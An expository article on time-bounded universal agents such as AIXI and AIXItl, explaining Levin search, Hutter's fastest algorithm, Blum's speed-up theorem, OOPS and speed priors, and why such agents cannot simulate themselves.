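# How time-bounded universal agents divide computation, and why they cannot simulate themselves

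## Universal agents and the cost of running programs

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a universal agent is a decision-maker that treats every computer program as a possible description of the world around it. It starts with no knowledge of physics, games or languages, and works only from the list of programs, a rule that gives shorter programs more weight, and a record of what has happened so far. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

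AIXI is a mathematical definition that no computer can carry out. A version that runs on a real machine has to limit the length of the candidate programs and the number of steps each may take. These limits determine much of what the agent can learn, especially about its own code and about other agents of the same kind.

### Length and running time

A program is a finite string of bits, and what it does depends on the machine that reads it. A universal machine can run any program by taking it as data, though this takes extra steps. A laptop with unlimited memory would qualify. A program written for one universal machine may be meaningless to another, but each machine can imitate the others using a fixed translator. Kusum (2026) states in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that moving a program to a universal machine therefore adds a fixed number of bits to its length, and that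 this number depends only on the machine being imitated.

A program's length is the number of bits in it, and its running time is the number of steps the machine takes to run it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because "print a million ones" is a short instruction. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a typical random string is its own shortest description, so one can only spell it out bit by bit.

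A program's length has little to do with how long it takes to run. A program that plays perfect chess can be short, because it needs only the rules and an instruction to try every continuation to the end of the game. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) lists chess among the problems that become trivial with infinite computing power. On any real computer, however, this program would never finish choosing its first move. A program that prints a million random bits must contain those bits, so it is about a million bits long, yet it finishes almost at once.

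A program's length also doesn't give a usable limit on its running time. If we could compute the longest running time among all programs of a given length that eventually stop, we could find out whether any program stops by running it for that long. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. Limiting an agent's running time therefore requires a separate bound.

### The universal mixture

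In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict a sequence of bits from an unknown source. His method runs every program, keeps those whose output agrees with the bits seen so far, and combines their predictions of the next bit in a weighted vote. A program that is L bits long has weight 2^(-L), which is the chance that coin flips fed to a universal machine spell out that program. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The weighted sum over all programs is called the universal mixture.

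Take a toy case in which only three programs fit the observed bits 010101. Real programs would be longer.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight | Share of the vote | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 01 repeated for ever | 1/8 | 8/11 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 01 three times, then only 1s | 1/32 | 2/11 | 1 |
| C | 6 bits | 01 four times, then only 0s | 1/64 | 1/11 | 0 |

The mixture assigns a probability of 9/11, or about 82%, to the next bit being 0. If a 0 arrives, B drops out and A's share rises to 8/9. C agrees with A until the tenth bit, when A prints a 1 and C prints a 0, and C drops out. The shares in the table don't depend on running time. They would be the same if A needed a billion steps for each bit and B needed ten.

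This scheme has strong guarantees. Log loss, a common score for predictions, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that the total log loss of a mixture never exceeds that of any of its members by more than the negative logarithm of that member's weight. With weights of 2^(-length), this margin is the member's length in bits. In the toy case, the mixture therefore does at most three bits worse than A on any sequence, of any length. Hutter's 2003 result also bounds the errors. If A generates the sequence, the squared differences between 1 and the probability given to the correct bit add up to less than about 1.04 over all time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a 2026 work on efficient prediction, states that with unlimited time, Solomonoff induction succeeds once the sequence is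 sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it.

The universal mixture cannot be computed. Some programs print a few bits and then no more, and no general test can determine whether such a program has stopped for good or is still working. A cleverer method would not help, because of a diagonal argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. The argument builds a program that uses a predictor to predict its own output and then does the opposite. In Sterkenburg's simplified version, the program can be built against any computable predictor. At each step, it runs the predictor and writes a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. The universal mixture does learn them all,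 so it cannot be computable.

### AIXI

Prediction alone involves no choices. To get an agent, Hutter put the mixture into a cycle. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action *a_k*, and the environment returns an observation *o_k* and a reward *r_k*, which is a number. The reward can be rare. In the chess example of Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, it is +1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The cycles go on until cycle *m*, the end of the agent's life. A rule that fixes an action for every possible history is a policy, and AIXI is the policy that picks its action by this formula:

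$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, ℓ(*q*) is its length, and *U* is the universal machine that runs it. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that, given the actions, output exactly the past observations and rewards and those of one imagined future. The square bracket holds the total reward in that future. The sums over *o* and *r* average across possible futures. The maxima between them represent the agent's later choices, and they alternate with the sums because the agent will see each observation before it acts again. The "arg max" at the front picks the action with the highest average.

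Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and two environments still fit the history. The first is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The second is 5 bits long and gives 0 for left and 3 for right. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the weighted reward is 1/8 for left and 3/32 for right, and AIXI goes left. If the second environment gave 5 for right, the weighted reward for right would be 5/32 and AIXI would go right, although it would still consider the first environment four times as likely.

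AIXI is the best possible agent only in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. In a given environment, some other agent may well do better (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). No agent could do better than that in general. Hutter (2003) gives an example with two environments. In each, the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none forever, and the action that is right in one is wrong in the other. An agent that does not know which environment it is in must fail in one of them. The weights are also open to dispute, since Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an unlucky choice of them makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and concludes that optimality in this sense is subjective.

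### Why AIXI is uncomputable and absent from its own hypotheses

The formula contains the universal mixture, so a computer probably cannot evaluate it. Leike and Hutter use another diagonal argument to show that no program can choose the same actions as the formula, even by some other method.

Suppose a program computes AIXI's actions. Then one can write an environment that runs this program and compares its output with the agent's actions. The environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the two agree, and a reward of 1 in every cycle from the first disagreement on. This environment is computable, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses, with a weight of, say, one in a thousand.

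Now let AIXI act in it. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and so on. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the value it computes for carrying on sinks towards 0, and at some point drops below one in a thousand. By then the hostile environment has predicted every reward correctly, so its weight has not fallen, and according to that hypothesis a change of course would bring full reward from then on. Changing course is therefore worth at least one in a thousand. An agent that maximises expected reward would do it, and yet by construction AIXI has kept to its program throughout. The contradiction means that the program cannot exist. (For any single fixed lifetime there is a finite table of correct actions, which a program could simply contain. What no program can do is produce the right table for every lifetime.)

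In 2012 Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit-computable, which means that some algorithm makes a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter later found that AIXI with an unlimited future, as originally defined, is not limit-computable. A version that accepts a value slightly below the best is limit-computable if we also redefine value so that rewards still count when the environment might end.

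AIXI is therefore missing from its own list of hypotheses, because everything on the list is a program, or at least something that a program can approximate from below, and AIXI is neither. A world that contains a second AIXI is generally not on the list either. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Similarly, AIXI's formula takes actions as inputs to *q* and contains nothing that predicts them, so in that sense AIXI has no self-model.

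More computing power does not solve this problem. Kusum describes giving every hypothesis access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The best predictor for the enlarged class then needs a stronger oracle, and the same happens at every further level. Reflective oracles, which randomise some of their answers, are the known exception.

### Realizability, simulation and prediction

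The guarantees for the universal mixture assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. This condition is called realizability, or a grain of truth in games, where the environment includes other players. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) restate the classic theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*: if the true environment has any positive weight, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the environment keeps changing.

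Leike and Hutter call the realizability assumption rather weak in AIXI's case, because the class of hypotheses is so large. That seems fair for weather or chess, but it is much less convincing when the world contains other agents of comparable power. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) objects that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment, and fails when the environment contains agents similar to the learner or stronger.

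Without realizability the guarantee no longer holds, and the universal mixture can fail to learn even a simple pattern. Wyeth and Hutter cite a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it and the other bits are uncomputable. The universal mixture never becomes reliably confident about the copied bits, but a mixture rescaled so that its probabilities add up to exactly 1 does learn them. So an agent outside the realizable case may still do well, but there is no general guarantee that it will.

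Simulating a program means running it step by step, while predicting it means finding out or estimating what it does by any method, including proof and learned regularities. For example, no computer will ever finish running a program that starts with a 0, flips it 2^1000 times and prints the result. But an even number of flips leaves the bit unchanged, so a person can work out in a few seconds that the answer is 0. Many programs have no such shortcut, or none that anyone knows of. The distinction matters because AIXI's formula relies on simulation alone, which means running *q* on the universal machine and using the output. A limit on steps directly restricts what an agent can simulate, but how far it restricts what the agent can predict is a separate question.

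### What a computable version has to decide

The obvious remedy is to consider only programs of at most *l* bits and to stop each after *t* steps. This makes the calculation finite, but it can still be very long. AIXItl, Hutter's computable agent, needs on the order of *t* · 2^*l* steps in every cycle. Suppose the length bound is 60 bits, which is too short to store the word "universal" as ordinary text, and the time bound is a million steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would then take about thirteen days to choose a single action.

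Better algorithms are unlikely to eliminate all of this computation. According to *Learning with Simulators* (2026), time-bounded universal probabilities can be computed efficiently, roughly speaking, only if one-way functions do not exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* gives an efficient form of Solomonoff's method, but assumes that one can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints given data within a time limit.

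A designer must therefore decide how to divide a finite number of steps among far too many candidates. Equal shares give a promising short program no more steps than a long and arbitrary one, but favouring short programs may leave too few steps for a long one that happens to be right. Under any rule, some programs will run out of steps before they produce anything, and the designer needs to know which. The agent's own program is likely to be one of them, since running it means running all the candidates too.

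## Sharing running time by program length: Levin search and its successors

AIXItl gives every candidate program the same number of steps. Levin search, which goes back to a result Leonid Levin published in 1973, instead halves a program's share of the running time for every extra bit of its length. It solves a large class of problems as fast as the best program for them, apart from a factor that doesn't depend on the problem's size. That factor can be astronomically large, and much of the later work tries to shrink it or turn it into a one-time addition to the running time.

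### Levin search

Levin search applies to problems whose answers are easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some trial and error, but a single multiplication confirms that 89 and 97 work. In general, given a quickly computable function *g* and a target *x*, the task is to find a *y* for which *g*(*y*) = *x*.

The search runs all programs side by side. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long receives a fraction 2^(-ℓ(*p*)) of all steps, so a 10-bit program gets one step in every 1,024. Like the weights in the universal mixture, these fractions add up to at most 1. A program can print anything, so the search checks each answer with *g* and counts the time for this check as part of that program's share. The search stops at the first correct answer.

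Suppose *p* on its own would need time(*p*) steps to produce a correct answer, including the check. Since it gets one step in every 2^ℓ(*p*), the search ends after at most about 2^ℓ(*p*) · time(*p*) steps. This holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs that nobody has thought of yet. Here are two such programs:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 bits | 30 bits |
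| Steps needed on its own | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of all steps | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,073,741,824 |
| Steps until the search has its answer | about 1 million | about 10.7 billion |

On its own, B runs a hundred times faster than A, but the search takes about ten thousand times as long to reach B's answer as to reach A's. If both programs solve the same problem, the search stops with A's answer after about a million steps, before B has run a single step.

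An ordinary computer cannot run infinitely many programs side by side, so in practice the search works in rounds. Each round has a budget of *T* steps, and every program runs from its beginning for at most 2^(-ℓ(*p*)) · *T* steps. If none succeeds, the budget doubles. With a budget of 524,288 steps, A gets 512 steps and fails. In the next round it gets 1,024 steps and succeeds, and all rounds together have taken at most 2.1 million steps. For B, a budget of 8.6 billion provides only 8 steps, which is too few. It succeeds in the next round, with a budget of 17.2 billion, and the total can reach 34 billion. Working in rounds can therefore take nearly four times the ideal number of steps, because repeating earlier work and overshooting in the last round can each nearly double the total.

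Solomonoff (1986), in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, justified this way of sharing time with a gambling analogy. A gambler can choose among several bets with the same prize but different prices and chances of winning, and wants to win once at the lowest average cost. Suppose one bet costs $10 and wins half the time, and another costs $1 and wins one time in ten. Starting with the $10 bet costs $10.50 on average, because half the time the gambler must also buy the $1 bet, while starting with the $1 bet costs $10 on average. The best order is to start with the bet that has the highest chance of winning per dollar and work down. In a search, the time needed to test a candidate corresponds to the price of a bet. This time isn't known in advance, but giving each candidate time in proportion to its probability comes close to the best order.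 Solomonoff estimates that repeatedly doubling the time budget slows the search by a factor of 2, but this omits the overshoot when the final budget is larger than needed.

Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) defines Kt as the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time, and shows how to search in order of increasing Kt. With lengths in bits and logarithms to base 2, one extra bit of length raises Kt as much as doubling the running time. Kt is about 20 for A and about 33 for B, and raising 2 to these powers gives the totals in the table.

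Levin's original two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, is mostly about what we now call NP-completeness. It also states that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and a modest added term, but it gives neither the algorithm nor a proof. Russian papers of the time were famous for such omissions, according to *The Levin Translation* (2024), a post on the Computational Complexity blog that accompanies an English version of the paper.

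### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Many problems have no quick way to check a solution. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, mentions matrix multiplication and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In chess, for example, no fast function can confirm that a move was the best available.

Hutter's algorithm checks programs instead of answers. It starts from a specification of the problem, which can be a correct but slow program, and searches for mathematical proofs that some other program always gives the same output within a stated time. Three processes run at once:

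- Process A gets 10% of the steps and goes through all possible proofs, shortest first. Some of them establish that a program *p* meets the specification and never takes more than *t_p*(*x*) steps on input *x*. Process A puts each such *p* on a list, together with *t_p*, which is itself a program that calculates the limit from the input.
- Process B gets another 10% and calculates these limits for the input at hand. It shares out its steps as Levin search does, so a pair on the list gets a fraction 2^(-ℓ(*p*)-ℓ(*t_p*)) of them. It records which program has the lowest limit so far.
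- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest limit for 1 step, then from the beginning for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, and switches whenever B has found a better one by the start of a round. When the program finishes, C prints the answer and everything stops.

Only C runs candidate programs, and it runs one at a time. For the others the algorithm relies on prediction, in the form of a proven limit on their running time. For every program *p* with such a proof, Hutter shows that the total time on input *x* is at most

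$$5 \cdot t_p(x) \;+\; d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) \;+\; c_p$$

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(\mathrm{proof})+1} \cdot O(\ell(\mathrm{proof})^2)$$

Here time_{*t_p*}(*x*) is the time it takes to calculate the limit, and *O* stands for "at most some fixed multiple of".

The factor of 5 comes from process C. If a program needs 1,024 steps, a round of 1,024 can stop just before the program finishes, and C then has to start a round of 2,048. Including that round, C's rounds add up to 4,095 steps, about four times what the program needs. Because C gets only 80% of all steps, the total running time is about five times what the program needs.

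The constant *c_p* is the time spent finding the proof. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) candidate proofs of at most ℓ bits, and checking one takes on the order of ℓ² steps. Process A runs at a tenth of full speed, which multiplies the time by 10. When the better program turns up, C may be in the middle of a long round with a worse one, which can multiply the delay by another 4. The middle term is the time spent calculating the limit. Its factor of 40 comes from the same 10 and 4, and its power of 2 arises because B gives only a small share of its steps to this particular pair.

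Hutter illustrates the result with matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about 2*n*³ steps for two *n* × *n* matrices, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes on the order of *n*^2.81. If there is an undiscovered method that takes *d* · *n*² log *n* steps, can be proved to work, and has a time limit that is quick to calculate, then Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large matrices in about 5*d* · *n*² log *n* steps.

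The overhead of Levin search is multiplicative, so the search takes a fixed multiple of the best program's running time, however long that is. Hutter's overhead is mostly additive, with a constant *c_p* that is the same for every input and becomes negligible on large enough inputs. An agent that evaluates the same function in every cycle would spend that time only once, because process A does not depend on the input and can resume where it stopped.

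This advantage requires limits that are much quicker to calculate than the programs are to run. For many programs no such limit is available, and the only way to find out how long they take is to run them. Hutter's example is programs for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In such cases the limit *t_p* is the running time itself, so the middle term becomes the running time multiplied by *d_p*, which brings back the huge factor.

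Hutter can use the shortest program that provably meets the specification as the specification. This gives a program that is only a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one and still obeys the time bound, so looking for longer programs saves at most a fixed number of steps. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the algorithm cannot be proved correct within its own proof system. Such a proof would also prove that the system is free of contradictions, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Process A will therefore never list the algorithm it belongs to, although Hutter can show from outside the system that the algorithm is correct.

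### Blum's speed-up theorem

Hutter needs the restriction to provable programs because some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for certain computable functions, every program that computes the function has an alternative that is, say, exponentially faster on all but finitely many inputs.

The proof uses a diagonal argument. Blum builds a function by going through the list of all programs and making the function differ somewhere from each program that answers too quickly. Checking whether a program is too quick requires running it up to a time limit, and the limit is longest for the programs at the top of the list. But the function needs to differ from each program only once, so on all large enough inputs the work on, say, the first hundred programs is over. A program that stores the outcome of that work in a table can skip it, and it is the slowest part of the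 calculation. Programs with longer tables can skip the work on the first thousand programs, or the first million. Each table exists, but no general method can produce them, because that would require knowing which programs will answer too quickly on some later input.

Hutter's algorithm can compute a function of this kind, so some other program must compute it exponentially faster. If the formal system contained a proof that the faster program is correct, process A would eventually find it. The running time of Hutter's algorithm would then stay within a fixed factor and a fixed additive term of the faster program's, which contradicts the exponential gap. The system therefore contains no such proof, and "fastest" in Hutter's title means fastest among programs that somebody could in principle prove correct. This restriction is mild for the problems people usually write programs for, since they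 often prove their algorithms correct anyway.

### A variant without additive terms?

The additive terms are the weak point of Hutter's result. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) presents an algorithm meant to avoid them. It works in rounds, with a budget *t* that doubles each round. In each round it writes out the first *t* · 2^(-ℓ) characters of every candidate proof of length ℓ, up to log *t* bits. If these characters end in the statement that a program *p* meets the specification within the limit *t_p*, the algorithm spends up to *t* · 2^(-ℓ(*p*)-ℓ(*t_p*)) steps computing the limit. At the end of the round it runs the program with the lowest limit for *t* steps. Chedid concludes that the total time is at most *O*(ℓ(*f*)²) · *t_p*(*x*), where *f* is the successful proof.

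This bound does not hold as stated. Chedid assumes, without giving an argument, that the algorithm stops in a round whose budget is no larger than *t_p*(*x*). But the algorithm cannot run *p* until it has written out the whole proof, which requires a budget of at least ℓ · 2^ℓ for a proof of ℓ bits. It also has to finish calculating the limit, which requires a budget of at least 2^(ℓ(*p*)+ℓ(*t_p*)) · time_{*t_p*}(*x*). So both of Hutter's additive terms remain. Suppose the shortest useful proof has 1,000 bits and leads to a program that answers in 100 steps. Chedid's formula gives a figure on the order of 10^8 steps, but the algorithm cannot start the program before its budget reaches 1,000 · 2^1000, or about 10^304.

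The factor ℓ(*f*)² is also too low. Later rounds include proofs longer than *f*, up to log *t* bits, but Chedid calculates the time to check them as if they were as short as *f*. If their real length is used, his derivation supports only a factor of (log *t*)², which grows with the running time, whereas Hutter's factor stays at 5. The variant is simpler than Hutter's algorithm and easier to run on a single processor, but it has the same start-up time and a worse time bound afterwards.

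### How large the constants are

An algorithm can be optimal up to a constant factor and still be useless. Hutter warns about this, noting that 10^42 is a constant, and one of his own arguments provides an example. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi describe a search called SIMPLE, which gives half its steps to the first program on a list, a quarter to the second, and so on, regardless of the programs' lengths. They suggest that it scales worse than SEARCH, a more careful form of Levin search. Hutter replies that SEARCH is also a program on the list, so SIMPLE runs it too and is slower only by a constant factor. If SEARCH is number 1,000 on the list, that factor is 2^1000.

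A machine that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 steps, or 2^118. Levin search on this machine could have found only programs whose length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of their running time is at most about 118. A program that runs for a million steps, or about 2^20, could therefore be at most about 98 bits long, which is about twelve characters of ordinary text.

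Additive constants can be even worse. Suppose that a problem has a quick check, so that both methods apply, and that the best program for it has 100 bits and a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. If we take the unknown multiple in *c_p* to be 1 and leave out the middle term, the two methods compare as follows:

| Steps the program needs on its own | Levin search | Hutter's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
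| 10^6 | about 10^36 | about 10^309 |
| 10^100 | about 10^130 | about 10^309 |
| 10^300 | about 10^330 | about 10^309 |

Hutter's algorithm is better here only for programs that need about 10^279 steps or more. Guarantees of this kind describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so an agent with a fixed time bound may never reach the range where they apply.

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber uses a race to show that constant factors matter. The last runner to finish an Olympic 100-metre final is only a constant factor slower than the winner. Schmidhuber adds that constants above 2^500 make no sense within this universe, and that one may regard both Levin search and the algorithm of Hutter, who was then working in his group, as "academic exercises". Levin doesn't seem to disagree, and in *The Tale of One-Way Functions* (2002) he calls 2^500 finite "only in a very philosophical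 sense".

The multiplicative factor depends on the search as well as the problem. It is 1 divided by the probability that the search assigns to a good program, and 2^(-ℓ(*p*)) is only one possible choice for that probability. In a suitable programming language, even a long program can have a high probability. Schmidhuber points out that in many languages an opening bracket always follows the word "while", so the bracket should not lower the program's probability. Solomonoff proves that the search is within a factor of 2 of the fastest possible if the probabilities already contain everything the searcher knows about the problem. He warns that this does not solve most of artificial intelligence, because somebody still has to put that knowledge into the probabilities.

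Language models offer one way to do that. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a method that gives a language model example inputs and outputs, has it write candidate programs, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on other examples. There are 10^100 possible programs of 50 symbols over an alphabet of 100, and blind guessing would need about that many attempts to hit a particular one. If the model writes a good program once in a thousand attempts, about a thousand attempts are enough, however long the program is. But on a problem unlike anything in its training data, the model may have almost no chance of writing the right program, and then the search is as impractical as blind guessing.

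### Reusing earlier solutions

A searcher can also learn better probabilities from its own successes. Levin search starts from nothing each time, even if it has just solved a nearly identical problem. If a new program can refer to an old one, a 10-bit reference might replace 100 bits of code and make the search 2^90 times faster. Chedid credits this idea to Solomonoff and thinks people have undervalued it.

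Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, first described in 2002, turns the idea into a general procedure for a sequence of tasks. It stores every successful program in a part of the memory that later programs can read and copy but not change. When a new task arrives, OOPS spends half of its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful program and add something to it. It tests these only on the new task, because on the earlier tasks the old program finishes before the computer reaches the added code. The other half goes to fresh programs, which have to solve all the tasks so far, although they too may call or copy stored code. Within each half, OOPS divides time as Levin search does, and it doubles the total until some program works.

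If the old solutions are useless, OOPS spends only half its time on them, which slows it by a factor of 2. Schmidhuber counts a second factor of 2 for the doubling and a third for cleaning up the memory after each failed program, so by his count OOPS is at most 8 times slower than an ideal search that starts with the same probabilities. If the overshoot in the last round is also counted, it would be up to 16 times slower.

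Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks the shortest solution takes more than a billion moves, but a program of a few lines can generate them all. Given only this puzzle, OOPS did not get beyond three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then had it start with 30 easier tasks, each to write some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It solved the first five by adding more and more code to a clumsy program. For the sixth it found a short program that calls itself and works for any number. It then took two or three more days to find a program of ten instructions that solves the Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks. The first three of these instructions raise the probability of the instructions in the earlier solution, which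 by Schmidhuber's estimate made the search about 1,000 times faster.

The experiment shows that reuse can shrink the constant by a large factor, but Schmidhuber gave the search considerable help. He raised the probabilities of several instructions needed for the puzzle and chose training tasks that require the same kind of program. He also calculates that a language with only the seven most useful instructions would have made the training unnecessary, at least for ten disks. Solving a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than attempting the final task directly, and OOPS cannot invent a good series by itself.

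Even with reuse, search time grows exponentially with the length of the new code a task requires. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the limits of known physics, might within a minute find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. By his figures, finding a 300-bit program of the same kind would take more than 10^21 years.

OOPS is also hard to use in an agent because it has to undo the effects of every failed program before it tries the next one. This is possible in a simulation, but a robot that has dropped a glass cannot go back and try something else. Schmidhuber therefore sketches an agent that experiments only inside its own model of the world. Each cycle has two time slots of fixed length. In the first, one copy of OOPS looks for a better program for predicting the environment. In the second, another copy uses the best such program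 so far to look for a series of actions with a high predicted reward, and the agent then carries out one action. Schmidhuber could not say whether this is a nearly optimal way for an agent to spend its time, or whether it would be better to combine OOPS with AIXItl.

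## Priors that penalise slow programs

Levin search divides computing time by giving long programs few steps, which has no bearing on whether those programs are right. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned the same schedule into a prior, the set of probabilities a predictor starts with before seeing any data. He objected that the universal mixture gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't match our intuitive idea of simplicity. The speed prior gives less weight to slow programs as well as to long ones.

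### From shares of time to degrees of belief

The prior is based on FAST, an algorithm Schmidhuber had described two years earlier in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. FAST is Levin search without a problem to solve. It runs all programs and records what they print. In phase *i*, it starts every program *p* of at most *i* bits from the beginning and runs it for 2^(*i*-ℓ(*p*)) steps, where ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. A program's Kt is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, and the program first finishes in the phase whose number is its Kt, rounded up.

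Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber makes it half as probable. The speed prior of a string *x* is

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \,\to_i\, x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the inner sum covers the programs whose output in phase *i* begins with *x*. Coin tosses give the same probabilities. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and if this takes *i* tosses, set a budget of 2^*i* steps. Then run a program whose bits come from further tosses, and halve the budget whenever the program reads a new bit. *S*(*x*) is the chance that the output begins with *x*.

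Suppose a program has *L* bits and needs *t* steps to print *x*. It first finishes in phase *i* ≈ *L* + log *t*, where it contributes 2^(-*i*) · 2^(-*L*). It also finishes in every later phase, contributing half as much each time, so its total contribution is twice the first. Since 2^(-*i*) is about 2^(-*L*)/*t*, the program's weight is 2^(-2*L*)/*t*, to within a factor of about 2.

Doubling the running time therefore halves the weight, while one extra bit of length divides it by 4. Length counts twice because a longer program gets fewer steps in each phase and is less likely to come up in the coin tosses. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) calls this prior *S_Fast* and introduces a variant, *S_Kt*, in which length counts only once, so a program's weight is 2^(-*L*)/*t*.

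Suppose two programs have both printed exactly the data seen so far. One is short and slow, and the other is longer and fast:

| | Slow program | Fast program | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 30 bits | |
| Steps so far | 2^40 (about a trillion) | 2^10 (1,024) | |
| Weight in the universal mixture | 2^-20 | 2^-30 | 1,024 to 1 for the slow program |
| Weight under *S_Kt* | 2^-60 | 2^-40 | about a million to 1 for the fast program |
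| Weight under *S_Fast* | 2^-80 | 2^-70 | 1,024 to 1 for the fast program |

If the programs disagree about the next bit, the universal mixture gives more weight to the slow program's prediction, while both speed priors give more to the fast one's. But if the fast program is wrong, it drops out, and the slow program can still end up with the most weight. Under *S_Kt*, a trillion steps reduce a program's weight as much as 40 extra bits of length, or five characters of text. A time bound like AIXItl's would exclude the slow program altogether.

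The running time *t* covers the whole sequence so far, so even a program that is always right loses weight as the data accumulate. If one program needs *n* steps to print *n* bits and another needs *n*², the odds shift towards the faster one by a factor of *n*. Schmidhuber had shown that only the fastest programs matter in the long run under his prior, and Filan and colleagues prove the same for *S_Kt*.

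### How well the speed priors predict

A predictor that always guesses the more probable bit makes a limited number of errors when a program of *L* bits generates the sequence without any randomness. Each time the predictor is wrong, the correct bit had a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the whole sequence falls by at least half. Under *S_Kt* that probability cannot fall below the weight of the generating program, 2^(-*L*)/*t*, so the predictor makes at most *L* + log *t* errors. Under *S_Fast* the limit is 2*L* + log *t*.

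If the program has 100 bits and takes *n*³ steps to print *n* bits, the limits for the first million bits are 160 errors with *S_Kt* and 260 with *S_Fast*. The universal mixture would make at most 100. In general, the limits grow only as log *n* if the program runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of *n*). But if the program takes 2^*n* steps, the limit is *L* + *n* errors in *n* guesses, which guarantees nothing. The universal mixture's limit would still be *L*.

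Many sources also involve chance. For these, Filan and colleagues prove a bound for *S_Kt*, on the condition that some program can calculate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, at least up to a fixed factor. Each prediction costs between 0 and 1, and the expected total cost exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities by at most

$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{\Lambda_n D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n)$$

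Here Λ_*n* is the informed predictor's expected loss over *n* predictions. It is at most *n*, so the excess is at most on the order of √(*n* log *n*), and the excess per prediction approaches zero as *n* grows. The constant factor in the *O* term depends on the source and can be large.

The proof does not work for *S_Fast*, because that prior counts program length twice. A particular series of *n* fair coin flips has a true probability of 2^(-*n*). The simplest program for it contains all *n* flips, so *S_Fast* gives it a weight of only about 2^(-2*n*), and the gap widens with every flip. Filan and colleagues suspect that *S_Fast* has no comparable bound for random sources, but they left the question open.

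Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, had already claimed good loss bounds for data drawn from the speed prior or from any prior it dominates. One prior dominates another if its probabilities never fall below a fixed fraction of the other's. He also proposed AIS, an agent that works like AIXI but uses the speed prior to predict. AIS's predictions converge to the truth if the speed prior dominates the environment.

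### Why a computable prior still takes so long

Both speed priors are computable, because one can run FAST for *k* phases, add up the contributions and bound what is missing. For *S_Fast*, all later phases together add at most 2^(-*k*). For *S_Kt*, the bound is 2/(*k*+1), which shrinks much more slowly because a great many programs are longer than *k* bits and some of them might finish almost as soon as the machine has read them.

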